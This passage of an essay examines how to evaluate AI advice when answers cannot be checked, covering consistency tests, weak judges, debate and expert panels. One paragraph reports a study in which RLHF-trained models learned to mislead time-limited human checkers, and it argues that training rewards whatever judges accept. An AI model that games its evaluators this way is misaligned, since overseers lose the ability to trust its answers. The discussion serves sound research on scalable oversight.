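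Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four chess checks despite having no ability to evaluate positions. Among existing models, though, consistency does seem to go with accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a forecaster's odds. If a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a trader can sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win. The trader collects $1.10 in total and has to pay out only $1. The models with fewer contradictions also tended to make better forecasts. But a machine with a coherent and mistaken picture of the world would also pass this test, because its odds would offer no guaranteed profit.

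### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a government asks a machine how to prevent a war, or a company asks one which of five businesses to enter. Nobody can replay the decision a hundred times to test the advice, and no proof checker can verify it. The outcome may come ten years later and depend mostly on things other than the advice.

Even if every outcome were a clear success or failure, the evidence would build up slowly. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 55%. To be reasonably sure which adviser is better, someone would need about 780 decisions from each. At ten major decisions a year per adviser, that would take 78 years.

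Some parts of the advice are easier to test. A machine that recommends a tariff can also forecast next quarter's prices, and people can soon compare the forecast with the actual prices. They can look for errors that they could have predicted, which is the test of efficiency relative to a group. They can also check whether the recommendation changes when they swap the names of two countries. These tests would be more reliable for exposing a bad adviser than for identifying a brilliant one, since a machine might forecast prices well and still misjudge what another government will do in a crisis.

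For the rest, evaluators have to rely on judges, who may be less able than the machine. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the machines' mistakes are independent of the judge's. A perfect machine will agree with the judge 80% of the time, and a machine that is right 90% of the time will agree 74% of the time. The judge still ranks the two correctly, but the measured gap between them is six points instead of ten. Telling them apart takes about 390 questions with this judge, compared with 36 with a perfect one.

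If the machine's mistakes are related to the judge's, the ranking can be wrong. A machine that shared all the judge's mistakes would always agree with the judge, so it would score higher than the perfect machine despite being wrong on a fifth of the questions. Training can push a machine in this direction, because it rewards whatever the judges accept. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to check models' answers. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but not more often right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Those models were much weaker than today's, and a stronger one could presumably be more persuasive.

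Weak judges can also underrate a machine. Commentators doubted one of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol, but the result of the game corrected them within hours. A twenty-year industrial policy has no such quick test, so the judges' first impression might be the only evaluation it ever gets.

Checking answers is already hard for ordinary exam questions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o flag questions whose official answers looked wrong, and a researcher with a background in computer science then reviewed 50 of them. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for the other 62%. Zhou and colleagues removed the flagged questions, and later removed about 12% of the remaining ones because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether an answer was correct. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the questions that judges cannot settle are probably harder than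 average, so dropping them removes some evidence about the strongest models.

Expert panels are more reliable and far more expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, which tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system passed. The organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. Mathematicians usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct, but there is no comparable agreement about foreign policy.

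Judges may be able to use one strong machine to expose another's mistakes. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. This is encouraging, but the debaters could quote from the story, which determined the right answer. Two machines arguing about a policy's effects over the next decade would have no text like that.

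*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The AI-written research papers that human graders rejected support this claim, because people could easily find their faults. Developers can also train a model more easily on tasks that a computer can mark, so much of the gap is probably real for now. But as machines improve, people will find it harder to see their remaining faults and some of their merits. If scores on open-ended work then stopped rising, the scores alone would not show whether the machines had stopped improving or the judges could no longer recognize the improvement.
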